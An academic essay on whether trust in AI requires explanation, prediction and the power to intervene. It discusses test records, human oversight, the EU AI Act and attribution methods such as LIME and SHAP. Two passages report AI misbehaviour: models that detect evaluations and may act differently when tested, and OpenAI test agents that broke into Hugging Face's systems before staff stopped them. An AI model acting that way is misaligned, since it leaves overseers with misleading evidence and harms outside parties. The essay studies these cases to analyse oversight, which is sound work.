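So far, the argument has been about whether explanations are necessary for trust in the thin sense of a well-founded expectation. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) considers several notions of trust and argues that explainability is not necessary for any trust in AI that matters. He finds it plausible that some of these notions require explainability, but argues that those are not appropriate for AI.

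Trust in a friend's good will may depend on explanation. If she cancels a visit, she may owe an explanation, because her reasons reveal whether she cares. A scanner has no good will to reveal. Someone who trusts it only to detect fractures needs good grounds to expect that it will. To reject Baron's conclusion, a critic has to find a notion of trust that both suits AI and requires explainability.

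Ning Fan replied the same year in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. Robertson (2025) describes the disagreement in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a "sound inductive basis" for it, meaning that past cases give them good grounds to expect the same in future. Fan holds that these systems are the wrong kind of thing to trust because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron and argues that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

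Whether a good record is enough for trust depends on what makes an inductive basis sound. Someone on Fan's side could argue that people cannot tell whether a system will succeed in new conditions unless they know why it succeeded in the past. The nurse in the hospital example had this problem, since her rule fitted 95% of the cases and was still wrong. But her colleague could find the right rule by experiment, without an explanation of how the model works. The example favours Baron and Robertson on explainability, but it also shows that a long record may be an unsound basis for trust if nobody has varied the conditions.

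Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends opaque AI in science on related grounds. Replying to Koskinen, he points out that scientists always risk being wrong when they generalise from past cases, even without AI. He concludes that people should not reject an opaque system merely because they are uncertain what determined its output. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it does not help people decide how much uncertainty to accept from a particular system.

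### Explanations that track behaviour

Zerilli thinks that machines which take over human roles should normally have to meet the standard people apply to one another's decisions. They would have to give reasons for their decisions as well as have a good record of accuracy, but they would not have to explain fully how they work. A city council that bans tall buildings, for example, gives the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, and nobody expects it to explain what happened in their brains.

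Zerilli borrows the idea of the "intentional stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance towards a thing means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person can predict a chess program's next move much more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by following its code. Zerilli does not claim that such programs literally want anything.

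Zerilli applies this to a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose its "beliefs" include the rule that prisoners are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. An observer can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence rates a 7 will get a low-risk score. If the system instead treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, knowing this would be enough to challenge the decision in court. Zerilli thinks such a summary can be much simpler than the system, and cites Dressel and Farid's study of a tool that uses up to 137 variables. The study found that a model using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool. This does not show that anyone could predict the tool's scores from those two facts, because two equally accurate models can still disagree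 about individual prisoners.

Zerilli treats prediction as a way to check an explanation. If the stated reasons led to the decision, an observer should be able to use them to predict similar decisions. But he does not think prediction is enough, because someone could simulate a system and predict everything it does without knowing why it does it. So he does not think accuracy is sufficient for trust either.

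Zerilli's standard is too weak for intervention, however. He discusses a risk model that uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well. Zerilli admits that it would be somewhat misleading but considers it valuable because it draws attention to a real pattern of disadvantage. But an official who deleted race from the prisoners' files to remove that pattern would not change any of the scores. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations to prevent malfunctions or control a system. His account therefore suggests that a judge reviewing a decision can know less about the system than the engineer who has to repair it.

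### Running a model at will

Shen rejects even Zerilli's modest demand for an explanation, but he does not think a published accuracy figure is enough. He distinguishes four levels of access to a model:

| Level | What a person can do | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she is unaware of the model | Nothing |
| 1 | Run the model to a limited extent, or not at all | What typical inputs and outputs look like |
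| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing how it works | How it performs on any task and any data |
| 3 | Run the model at will and understand its workings | What it has learned and how it reaches its outputs |

Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen thinks people trust a model to fulfil a particular contract. He defines a contract by the data the model will meet, the tasks it has to perform and the standard for success. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

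P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)

B stands for everything people know about the model's behaviour, in the form of "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. For example, a tester finds that a model recognises a picture but misclassifies it when it is rotated, and concludes that the model will probably misclassify other rotated pictures. A developer can also produce a certificate without running the model, by proving from its design that the order of its inputs doesn't affect its output.

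Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance to the contract and how easily people can understand them. A mathematical proof may score 5 on correctness but only 1 or 2 on the other two. A test on data the developers held back during training may score 4 on relevance if the data resemble the cases the model will be used on.

His argument that level 2 is sufficient follows from these definitions. To judge whether a model will fulfil a contract, a person needs to know how it performs on the relevant tasks and data. She can find this out if she can run it on anything she likes, so she does not need level 3. He is more cautious in arguing that level 2 is necessary. He accepts that people can sometimes judge a simple model by reading it, but says that reading is not enough on many real problems. Programmers test complicated software even when they have read every line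 of the code.

The argument that a good record of accuracy is enough for trust holds in principle, but thorough testing is harder than it sounds. A model with 60 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶⁰ possible cases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 36,500 years. Testers have to choose which cases to try, and knowing how the model works can help them choose. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can expect the classifier to fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon, even before collecting such pictures. He also concedes that understanding helps when people cannot yet define the contract, meaning what they trust the model to do. For example, someone may see that a model is unfair before she can say which definition of fairness it violates.

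The argument for necessity leaves open who has to run the model. A pacemaker patient cannot test the device at will, and a loan applicant may not know that a model is involved. If everyone personally needed level 2 access, Shen would have to call the patient's trust unwarranted. It makes more sense to require that someone competent can run the model and report the results. Shen recommends this too, and treats trust in developers and companies as a separate problem.

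Choosing the inputs is a kind of intervention. When a tester erases the tag from a scan and leaves everything else unchanged, she intervenes in Woodward's sense and learns about effects. Shen modelled his levels on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal knowledge, where the second rung is intervention. Shen holds that many real problems require level 2, so he comes close to accepting that trust requires both prediction and knowledge of effects, but he rejects the claim that people need explanations to get them.

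Shen only partly supports the two-requirement view, because running a test gives nobody the power to intervene in real use. The tester changes the output for a copy of a scan, but the patient's treatment stays the same. She also doesn't learn what would happen if the developers retrained the model or the hospital stopped using it. Shen thinks people should first estimate how trustworthy a system is, then use that estimate and the risks to decide how much human involvement to keep. He therefore treats the need to intervene in use as dependent on how far people trust a system, while the two-requirement view treats the power to intervene as a condition of trusting it at all.

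### Accurate systems and good decisions

In a 2026 paper, Buijsman gives a different argument against relying on accuracy. Those who defend relying on it care about outcomes, so he asks whether accurate systems produce good ones. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on what she does with the system's output.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether a tumour is visible on 100 scans. Both are right about 74, only the system is right about 16, only the doctor is right about 6, and both are wrong about 4. The system is therefore 90% accurate and the doctor 80%. The system's accuracy is fixed, but the number of scans the doctor gets right with its help depends on how she handles the 22 on which they disagree. She gets 80 right if she always keeps to her own judgement, 90 if she always follows the system, 96 if she always chooses the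 correct judgement, and 74 if she always chooses the wrong one.

Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored good advice or followed bad advice. He thinks good explanations would help them tell the two apart, though he admits the evidence for this is limited. His stronger point is that a system's accuracy does not determine how well people decide with its help. The experiments support this whether or not explanations help.

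Buijsman also argues that explanations help institutions correct their mistakes over time. Someone who is refused a benefit may be able to show that the data about her were wrong. But if she accepts the data and objects to how the system weighed them, she has to know how it weighed them. Henin and Le Métayer propose that people could instead suggest a different boundary between acceptance and refusal and test it against the system's own. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's current boundary lies, so it is hard to say what a proposed boundary would change or why it would be better.

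Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent a mistake from recurring. When Tesla's software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the reason from the shape and colour, but subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose. Buijsman concedes that even knowing the cause may not be enough, because developers have few ways to change a system other than retraining it, and changes to its internal parameters can have unexpected effects. So an explanation helps to improve a system only if someone can act on it and roughly predict what the change will do. This point supports the view that trust requires both prediction and intervention more directly than his point about accuracy does.

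Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, there is no argument from outcomes against using it. He would give opaque systems a different role in decisions rather than ban them. He also distinguishes whether people may use a system from whether they have good reason to believe its outputs, and he does not claim that believing them requires an explanation. He and the computational reliabilists can therefore both be right. A hospital may have good reason to believe that a system is 90% accurate and still be wrong to introduce it, because its doctors cannot tell when to follow it.

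### When a record stops predicting

A record of accuracy is limited evidence even about the system itself. If a tool makes no errors in 3,000 cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the 3,000 cases are a random sample of the cases it will be used on, and that the tool does not change.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that new cases will resemble the tested ones. Shen describes early medical models that developers trained on data from one hospital and wrongly expected to work at another. The evidence supported only the conclusion that the models would do well on patients like those at the first hospital. More tests there would have made the developers more confident about that hospital but given no evidence about the second.

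Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, but updating the model replaces that function with another. Suppose the old version made 50 errors in 1,000 scans, all on images from one old scanner, and the hospital's staff had learned to catch them. The new version makes only 30 errors, but they are on easy-looking scans that nobody double-checks. The new version has the better record, yet the hospital now misses 30 errors where it used to miss none. What the staff knew about the old version's mistakes no longer helps them, and they have to learn where the new version fails.

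Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its record on tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

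Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the cases it takes to be real, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 2% of tests, the testers will see it break the rule in 4.9% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, they will see about 4%, which is misleading, but not severely. If it recognises 90%, they will see 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would only make them more certain of the wrong figure. The result from one experimental run doesn't show how far this distorts the records of models in use, and a model may also recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

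Evaluation awareness also weakens an assumption in Zerilli's argument. He says that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so people can assume that a system will act on its apparent "beliefs". That was reasonable for the classifiers he had in mind. But a model can mislead its testers without a motive to deceive if training has made its behaviour depend on features that tests have and real cases lack, much as the hospital's model depended on the tag.

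Shen could answer that level 2 access is still sufficient, because a tester who can run the model on any input can run it on inputs that look exactly like real ones. The tester could also keep the task the same and add or remove signs of a test to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This would work if the tester knew which signs the model responds to, but they may be as hard to guess as the red sports car. The surest way to get realistic cases is to record what the model does in actual use. By then people are already exposed to its mistakes, and the record can protect them only if somebody can act on it.

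## If people can intervene, do they still need to trust?

A manager who checks every figure her new bookkeeper enters does not trust him yet. If she stops checking after a year, most people would say she has come to trust him. Trust seems to begin when control ends, which is hard to reconcile with the view that trust requires the power to intervene. A doctor who watches a diagnostic system closely and overrides it whenever she disagrees has that power, but she does not seem to trust the system.

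### Relying without monitoring

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) build on an account of "trust as anti-monitoring". Monitoring means checking, after deciding to rely on someone, whether they have done the job. For example, a doctor monitors a medical AI system when she discusses its output with colleagues or looks into the quality of its data. The more she trusts the system, the less she monitors it.

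In the full kind of trust, which Ferrario and Loi call paradigmatic, a person monitors little and also believes that the system is trustworthy. They compare four doctors:

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds to believe the system is trustworthy | A trained doctor who has used it many times and knows its error patterns | A careful doctor who thinks it works well as long as someone catches its obvious errors |
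| Lacks such grounds | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

They argue that explainability fosters trust if and only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief causes the user to monitor the system less. They doubt that explainability does this for a doctor using the system. Developers can measure a system's reliability without explaining how it works, and a doctor would be wrong to monitor an explainable model less than an opaque one that has succeeded on more cases and a wider variety of them.

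Using an explanation to check an output is also a form of monitoring. In one example, a dermatologist disagrees with a system about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because, on average, it is more accurate than doctors with her experience. An explanation method then highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output. They lie far from the lesion, so she keeps her own diagnosis. The explanation helped her because she was checking the system closely.

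*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes a similar conflict between attitudes. Explanations help only people who examine them critically, but trusting a system means setting aside questions about its reliability, so nobody can examine a system's explanations critically and trust the system at the same time.

But people can intervene first and trust later. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can increase later trust only if they have helped developers make the system more reliable and tests confirm the improvement. This overlooks what the user learns. If explanations show a doctor that the system's errors all come from one old scanner's images, she can check only those images. She then has good reason to monitor the system less, even though it is no more reliable than before. The trained doctor in Ferrario and Loi's own example seems justified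 in trusting the system partly because he learned its error patterns and discussed its internal logic with the engineers. Being able to predict a system's errors can therefore justify relying on it without monitoring.

### Control that adds to trust

Researchers debated how trust relates to control well before current AI systems. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, accept that control excludes trust in the narrow sense of trusting the other party's own willingness and competence. But relying on someone requires what they call global trust, which can also rest on checks and guarantees. A manager may not trust a bookkeeper enough to hand him the accounts without safeguards, but she may hand them over if an auditor comes every three months.

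Castelfranchi and Falcone add that control can even increase trust in the restricted sense, by making the other party more willing or more effective. They distinguish control meant to prevent mistakes from control meant to prevent damage after a mistake.

This only partly applies to AI. The bookkeeper may take more care because he knows about the audit, but an ordinary classifier gives the same output whether or not anyone is watching. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test record will mislead its overseers. To control an AI system, people mostly have to limit in advance what it can do or correct its errors afterwards.

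### A driver who can brake

A driver can take over from her self-driving car at any time, but she has done so only twice in a year. She has the power to intervene but does not constantly supervise the car, so that power cannot be what rules out trust. A nervous passenger is in the opposite position, since he watches every bend but cannot intervene.

We could find out what the driver trusts by asking whether she would stay in the car if someone removed the brake pedal. If she would, she trusts the car itself, and the brake is an extra safeguard. Otherwise, she trusts the car only in combination with her own ability to stop it. Her answer may differ between a dry motorway and a snowy mountain road, as one would expect if people trust a system to do particular things under particular conditions.

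A driver who can brake a self-driving car still needs to trust it. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react at 108 km/h, the car travels 45 metres before she touches the pedal, and she depends on it for that distance however closely she is watching.

The brake also protects her only if she notices that she needs it. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 km. If she pays attention and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, she faces an uncorrected one every 100,000 km. If her mind wanders and she corrects only one in ten, she faces one about every 11,000 km, which is hardly better than having no brake.

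A driver supervising a self-driving car will probably let her mind wander. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job too dull for a normal person to stay focused on. They also cite Parasuraman and Manzey's term "learned carelessness" for what may happen when people monitor a system that works well for a long time. It is rational for them to turn to other tasks, but they may then miss the rare failure. This is the main weakness of the reply that people can hold their power to intervene in reserve. The driver's trust may be reasonable given the car's record, but it may still make her brake less useful.

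Ferrario and Loi's account also gives the intervention requirement some unexpected support. They imagine a doctor who has read about a system's test results and justifiably believes that it is trustworthy. She wants to supervise it, control it or test its outputs, but she is not free to. Ferrario and Loi deny that she has warranted trust, because her belief is not the reason she monitors the system so little. If they are right, a person's failure to monitor shows trust only when she could have monitored.

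But this requires less than the power to correct errors. The pacemaker patient who gradually stopped checking her pulse could have kept checking it, although she could not have repaired the device. Her case fits Ferrario and Loi's account of trust but not the view that everyone who trusts a system needs the power to intervene in it.

### Trusting the system and trusting the arrangement

A patient usually depends on the AI system, the person who oversees it and the procedure for stopping it. Ferrario and Loi discuss the system and its overseer together as the "AI-user dyad", and argue that explanations can contribute to the public's trust in the dyad even if they do not contribute to the doctor's trust in the system.

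Suppose a system misses 10 tumours in 1,000 scans, and a radiologist who reviews the scans finds 8 of them. Together they miss only 2. If she trusts the system so much that she stops reviewing the scans, they miss all 10. The patient's trust in the two together is therefore well founded only while the radiologist's trust in the system is limited. Ferrario and Loi describe it as an apparent paradox that, to trust AI, the public must be able to trust its users not to trust it fully. The paradox is only apparent because the patient is trusting the system as checked by the radiologist, while the radiologist is trusting the system alone.

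*Attitudinal Tensions* suggests a similar division of labour, in which some people trust and others deliberate. It also notes that a person can take an unquestioning attitude towards the people and organisations around a system, as well as the system itself.

So people still need trust when there is control, but they have to trust different things. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that control requires new trust in the control itself or in the controller. The patient now needs reason to expect that the radiologist will look carefully and that the hospital will suspend the system if it deteriorates.

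Those grounds may be harder to get than evidence about the system. Developers can test a model on large numbers of old scans, but data on how well a particular doctor works with it are scarce. Ferrario and Loi add that patients are unlikely to see such data, since poor results would stigmatize the doctor and the hospital. They propose explainability as a substitute for the data, because a doctor who understands the system better may be better at spotting its errors. This is plausible, but they support it with general arguments, not experiments. If explanations turned out not to help doctors find errors, they would give patients no reason to trust the arrangement more.

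### What makes the power to intervene real

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to judge the overseer's part in the arrangement. They assume that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk and ask when a person can reliably do that. They answer that she can if and only if she has causal power (she can make a difference) and epistemic access (she knows enough about her situation), and also meets two further conditions:

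- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or cannot keep her attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

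Causal power covers intervention, and epistemic access covers prediction, since a person has to predict what a system will do to know which risks are imminent. The two-requirement view has no counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions. A night doctor may know that a system is wrong and have the authority to overrule it, yet fail to do so because she has been awake for 24 hours. Sterz and colleagues also describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness in a hiring system and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable.

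Some safeguards can weaken oversight. If people have to file a report whenever they override an output, they may pay more attention, but they may also leave a wrong output alone because they don't think they could justify the change. Time pressure can damage two conditions at once. For example, a warning may leave the overseer a few seconds to work out what is wrong and even less time to press the button.

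There is some evidence that people experience power and knowledge as connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the participants without a choice actually knew less. But they suggest that giving people information about a system may not make them feel informed if they have no real say in what happens.

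*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. It recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy, and suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers cannot prevent bad ones. A more varied job might help the bored fleet overseer more than a better explanation of the vehicles would.

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight, not trust, so their account cannot show that trust requires both prediction and intervention. But it does show that the two requirements fit best when a patient trusts the whole arrangement of AI and human oversight. Someone in that arrangement, though not necessarily the patient, then has to be able to predict the system's errors and act on them.

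### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar idea into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the wording from the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. It lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances":

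| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Prediction |
| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | Protection against misplaced trust |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge of what the system has produced |
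| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to intervene |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state | Power to intervene |

The first point implies some ability to predict, because nobody can recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect. The second fits Ferrario and Loi's paradox, since the law discourages overseers from trusting the system too much. Article 26(2) separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

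None of the five points expressly says that an overseer must know what will happen after she overrides an output. The requirement of a safe state covers part of this gap, because an operator who presses a well-designed stop button doesn't have to work out the consequences herself. But it would not help a doctor who rejects a diagnosis and has to choose another treatment.

Sterz and colleagues also object that the list mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding limitations. They add that it singles out one psychological bias among many and leaves out the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand as much as the output. The list also doesn't define effective oversight, and they think courts will need a definition.

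These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, FEDIL gives a new start date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

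### A stop that came late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, show that being able to stop a system is of little use until someone realises it needs to be stopped.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to one of the cybersecurity tests, but the on-call team advised them that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took an affected internal service offline and made some changes. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

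The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. A further alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been involved. It then stopped the tests and began to contain the agents.

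That was nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the first alert. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms it had causal power but lacked epistemic access. On 27 June its staff had seen a warning, found the test behind it and considered whether to stop, but they failed to predict what the agents might do next, so their power to intervene was of little use.

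OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But a halt on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since other tests might have gone ahead. Hugging Face was in a worse position. It could replace its stolen credentials but could not stop the tests, and it did not know until 20 July that they were connected to the attack.

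## Do explanations of single decisions support prediction and intervention?

Someone who can correct or stop an AI system also needs to know when to do so and what will happen as a result. The best-known explanation methods are meant to help by explaining one output at a time. A loan officer using such a method learns why the model rejected a particular applicant, but not how it treats applicants in general. The explanation supports prediction if she can use it to forecast the model's output for other inputs, and intervention if she can use it to identify what to change to get a different result.

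LIME and SHAP, the two most familiar methods, are about ten years old. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace XAI as an organised field to a programme started in 2016 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They think the field has reached an impasse and that experts should verify the outputs of opaque models instead of trying to explain them.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

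Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one input with a model simple enough to read. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME works as follows:

1. It lists the words in the text and marks each one as present (1) or absent (0), whatever form the classifier itself uses.
2. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each copy.
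3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It picks a small number of words and finds the weighted sum of them that best reproduces the classifier's outputs on the copies.

In the last step LIME looks for the sum g that makes the total error as small as possible:

error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the output of the simple sum, and π(z) is the weight from step 3. For a picture, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

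The weights in the simple sum are the explanation, and each weight predicts the effect of deleting a word. If "host" has a weight of 0.3, the sum predicts that deleting "host" will lower the classifier's probability by 0.3. Anyone who can run the classifier can test this prediction by deleting the word.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do worse on texts without such words, which she could not have predicted from its accuracy alone. She can also remove the message headers and retrain it. That would not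 be enough, because Ribeiro and colleagues found that without the headers the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters. But in their experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to greatly improve a classifier of this kind.

The forecasts hold only near the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that no weighted sum will be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even there, and that the simple description may lack the terms needed to explain a decision. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, a list of important patches cannot express that reason.

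Afroogh and colleagues object more generally that if the simple model matched the original completely, the original would not be opaque, so the simple model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They overlook the possibility that the simple model is faithful near one input but not everywhere. LIME's users can measure how closely the weighted sum matches the classifier on the altered copies of an input, so they can tell how faithful it is near that input, but not how far from it the match will hold.

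### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings according to what each member adds.

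The hospital model that flags a scan if and only if it carries a portable scanner's tag can show how this works. Suppose the model also receives the patient's ward as an input but ignores it. A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, so the average output over the 1,000 original scans is 0.5. Now take a tagged scan from ward A. Someone who learns only the ward will expect an output of 0.95, because 475 of the 500 scans from ward A carry the tag. When she then learns about the tag, her expectation rises to 1. If she had learned about the tag first, her expectation would have gone straight from 0.5 to 1, and the ward would have added nothing. SHAP averages over both orders:

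| Order | Added by the ward | Added by the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Ward first | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tag first | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average. With M features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features. v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this one has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before.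 Each feature has 2ᴹ⁻¹ such groups, so in practice people estimate the contributions. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimation methods, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum much as LIME does.

In the hospital example, SHAP gives the ward nearly half of the credit, although the model ignores the ward. This would reassure the nurse who thought that the model flagged scans from ward A, but she would still be wrong once the hospital bought new scanners. SHAP credits the ward because ward and tag are linked in the data. Lundberg and Lee allow users to simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. A user who does so fills in the unknown tag from all 1,000 scans, not just those from ward A. The ward's value then becomes 0 and the tag's 0.5, which is right for this model. Two calculations both called SHAP can therefore support opposite conclusions about which change would affect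 the model's output.

### What an attribution does not reveal

An attribution can identify the right feature and still mislead someone about the effect of changing it. Suppose a lender's score is f(x) = x(4 − x), where x is the number of credit cards an applicant has. The score is 0 with no cards, 3 with one, 4 with two, 3 with three and 0 with four.

An applicant has three cards, and the method compares her with a baseline applicant who has none. The number of cards is the only feature, so its attribution is the whole difference between their scores, +3. She may conclude that cards help and take out a fourth. This lowers her score from 3 to 0, whereas giving up a card would have raised it to 4. If she had started with four cards, the attribution would have been 0, and she might have concluded that cards made no difference, even though giving up two would have raised her score from 0 to 4.

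The +3 is a correct comparison of her score with that of someone who has no cards. But she wanted to know how changing her number of cards would affect her score, and the +3 doesn't show this because the score can rise or fall between zero cards and the number she has.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along the path from the baseline to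 the input.

Their main theorem concerns a person who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising a feature slightly would raise the output or that it would lower it. Sensitivity and specificity are the lowest rates at which she is right when one hypothesis or the other is true, over all the models that fit it. The theorem states that

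specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin, without using the attribution, gives 0.5 for each and so reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. One can keep the curve the same near the applicant and change its shape elsewhere until the attribution equals any chosen number. A curve that rises near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

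So raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and the output may be sensitive to a feature with an attribution of zero. Two models with different attributions may also behave the same way near the input. The theorem requires a family of models flexible enough to produce these mismatches, as neural networks are, and a baseline that includes cases away from the input. It does not apply to someone who knows the model is linear, because attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models.

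Because the theorem describes the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They then used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's plain slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets. In the credit card case, the slope at three cards is 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, which correctly indicates that a fourth card would lower the output.

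People do draw these invalid conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival measure.

Their own remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, and can assume that the model's output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would let her detect such a response more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. This supports Shen's view that running a model at will can give people what they expect from explanations. But the tester has to suspect the watermark before she can test for it. The newsgroup case suggests that attributions are good at raising such suspicions, though they cannot confirm them.

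### The nearest case with a different answer

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have worked, so it cannot get the direction wrong as an attribution can. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe the usual method, which they take from Wachter and colleagues. Among all the inputs that would have received a different decision, it searches for the one closest to the actual input:

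minimise distance(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

Here x₀ is the applicant's real data and h is the model's decision. Developers can exclude implausible inputs from the search. They also choose how to measure distance, and different measures can lead to different explanations for the same person.

In Karimi and colleagues' example, a bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × balance is at least 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the bank rejects her. The rejection has two true explanations, that she would have got the loan with a salary of 100,000 and that she would have got it with a balance of 30,000.

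Baron doubts that such explanations give people more than part of the causal information they need, and his doubt applies even to this simple rule. Suppose the applicant hears only the explanation about salary and concludes that the bank wants people who earn 100,000. Her friend earns exactly that and has a balance of 20,000, but he scores 200,000, so the bank rejects him too. If she had heard both explanations, she could have worked out that a dollar in the bank counts as much as five dollars of salary, but only by assuming that the model adds up its inputs, which she couldn't have learned from either explanation. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, counts Baron among the critics who think counterfactual methods without a causal basis lead to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations.

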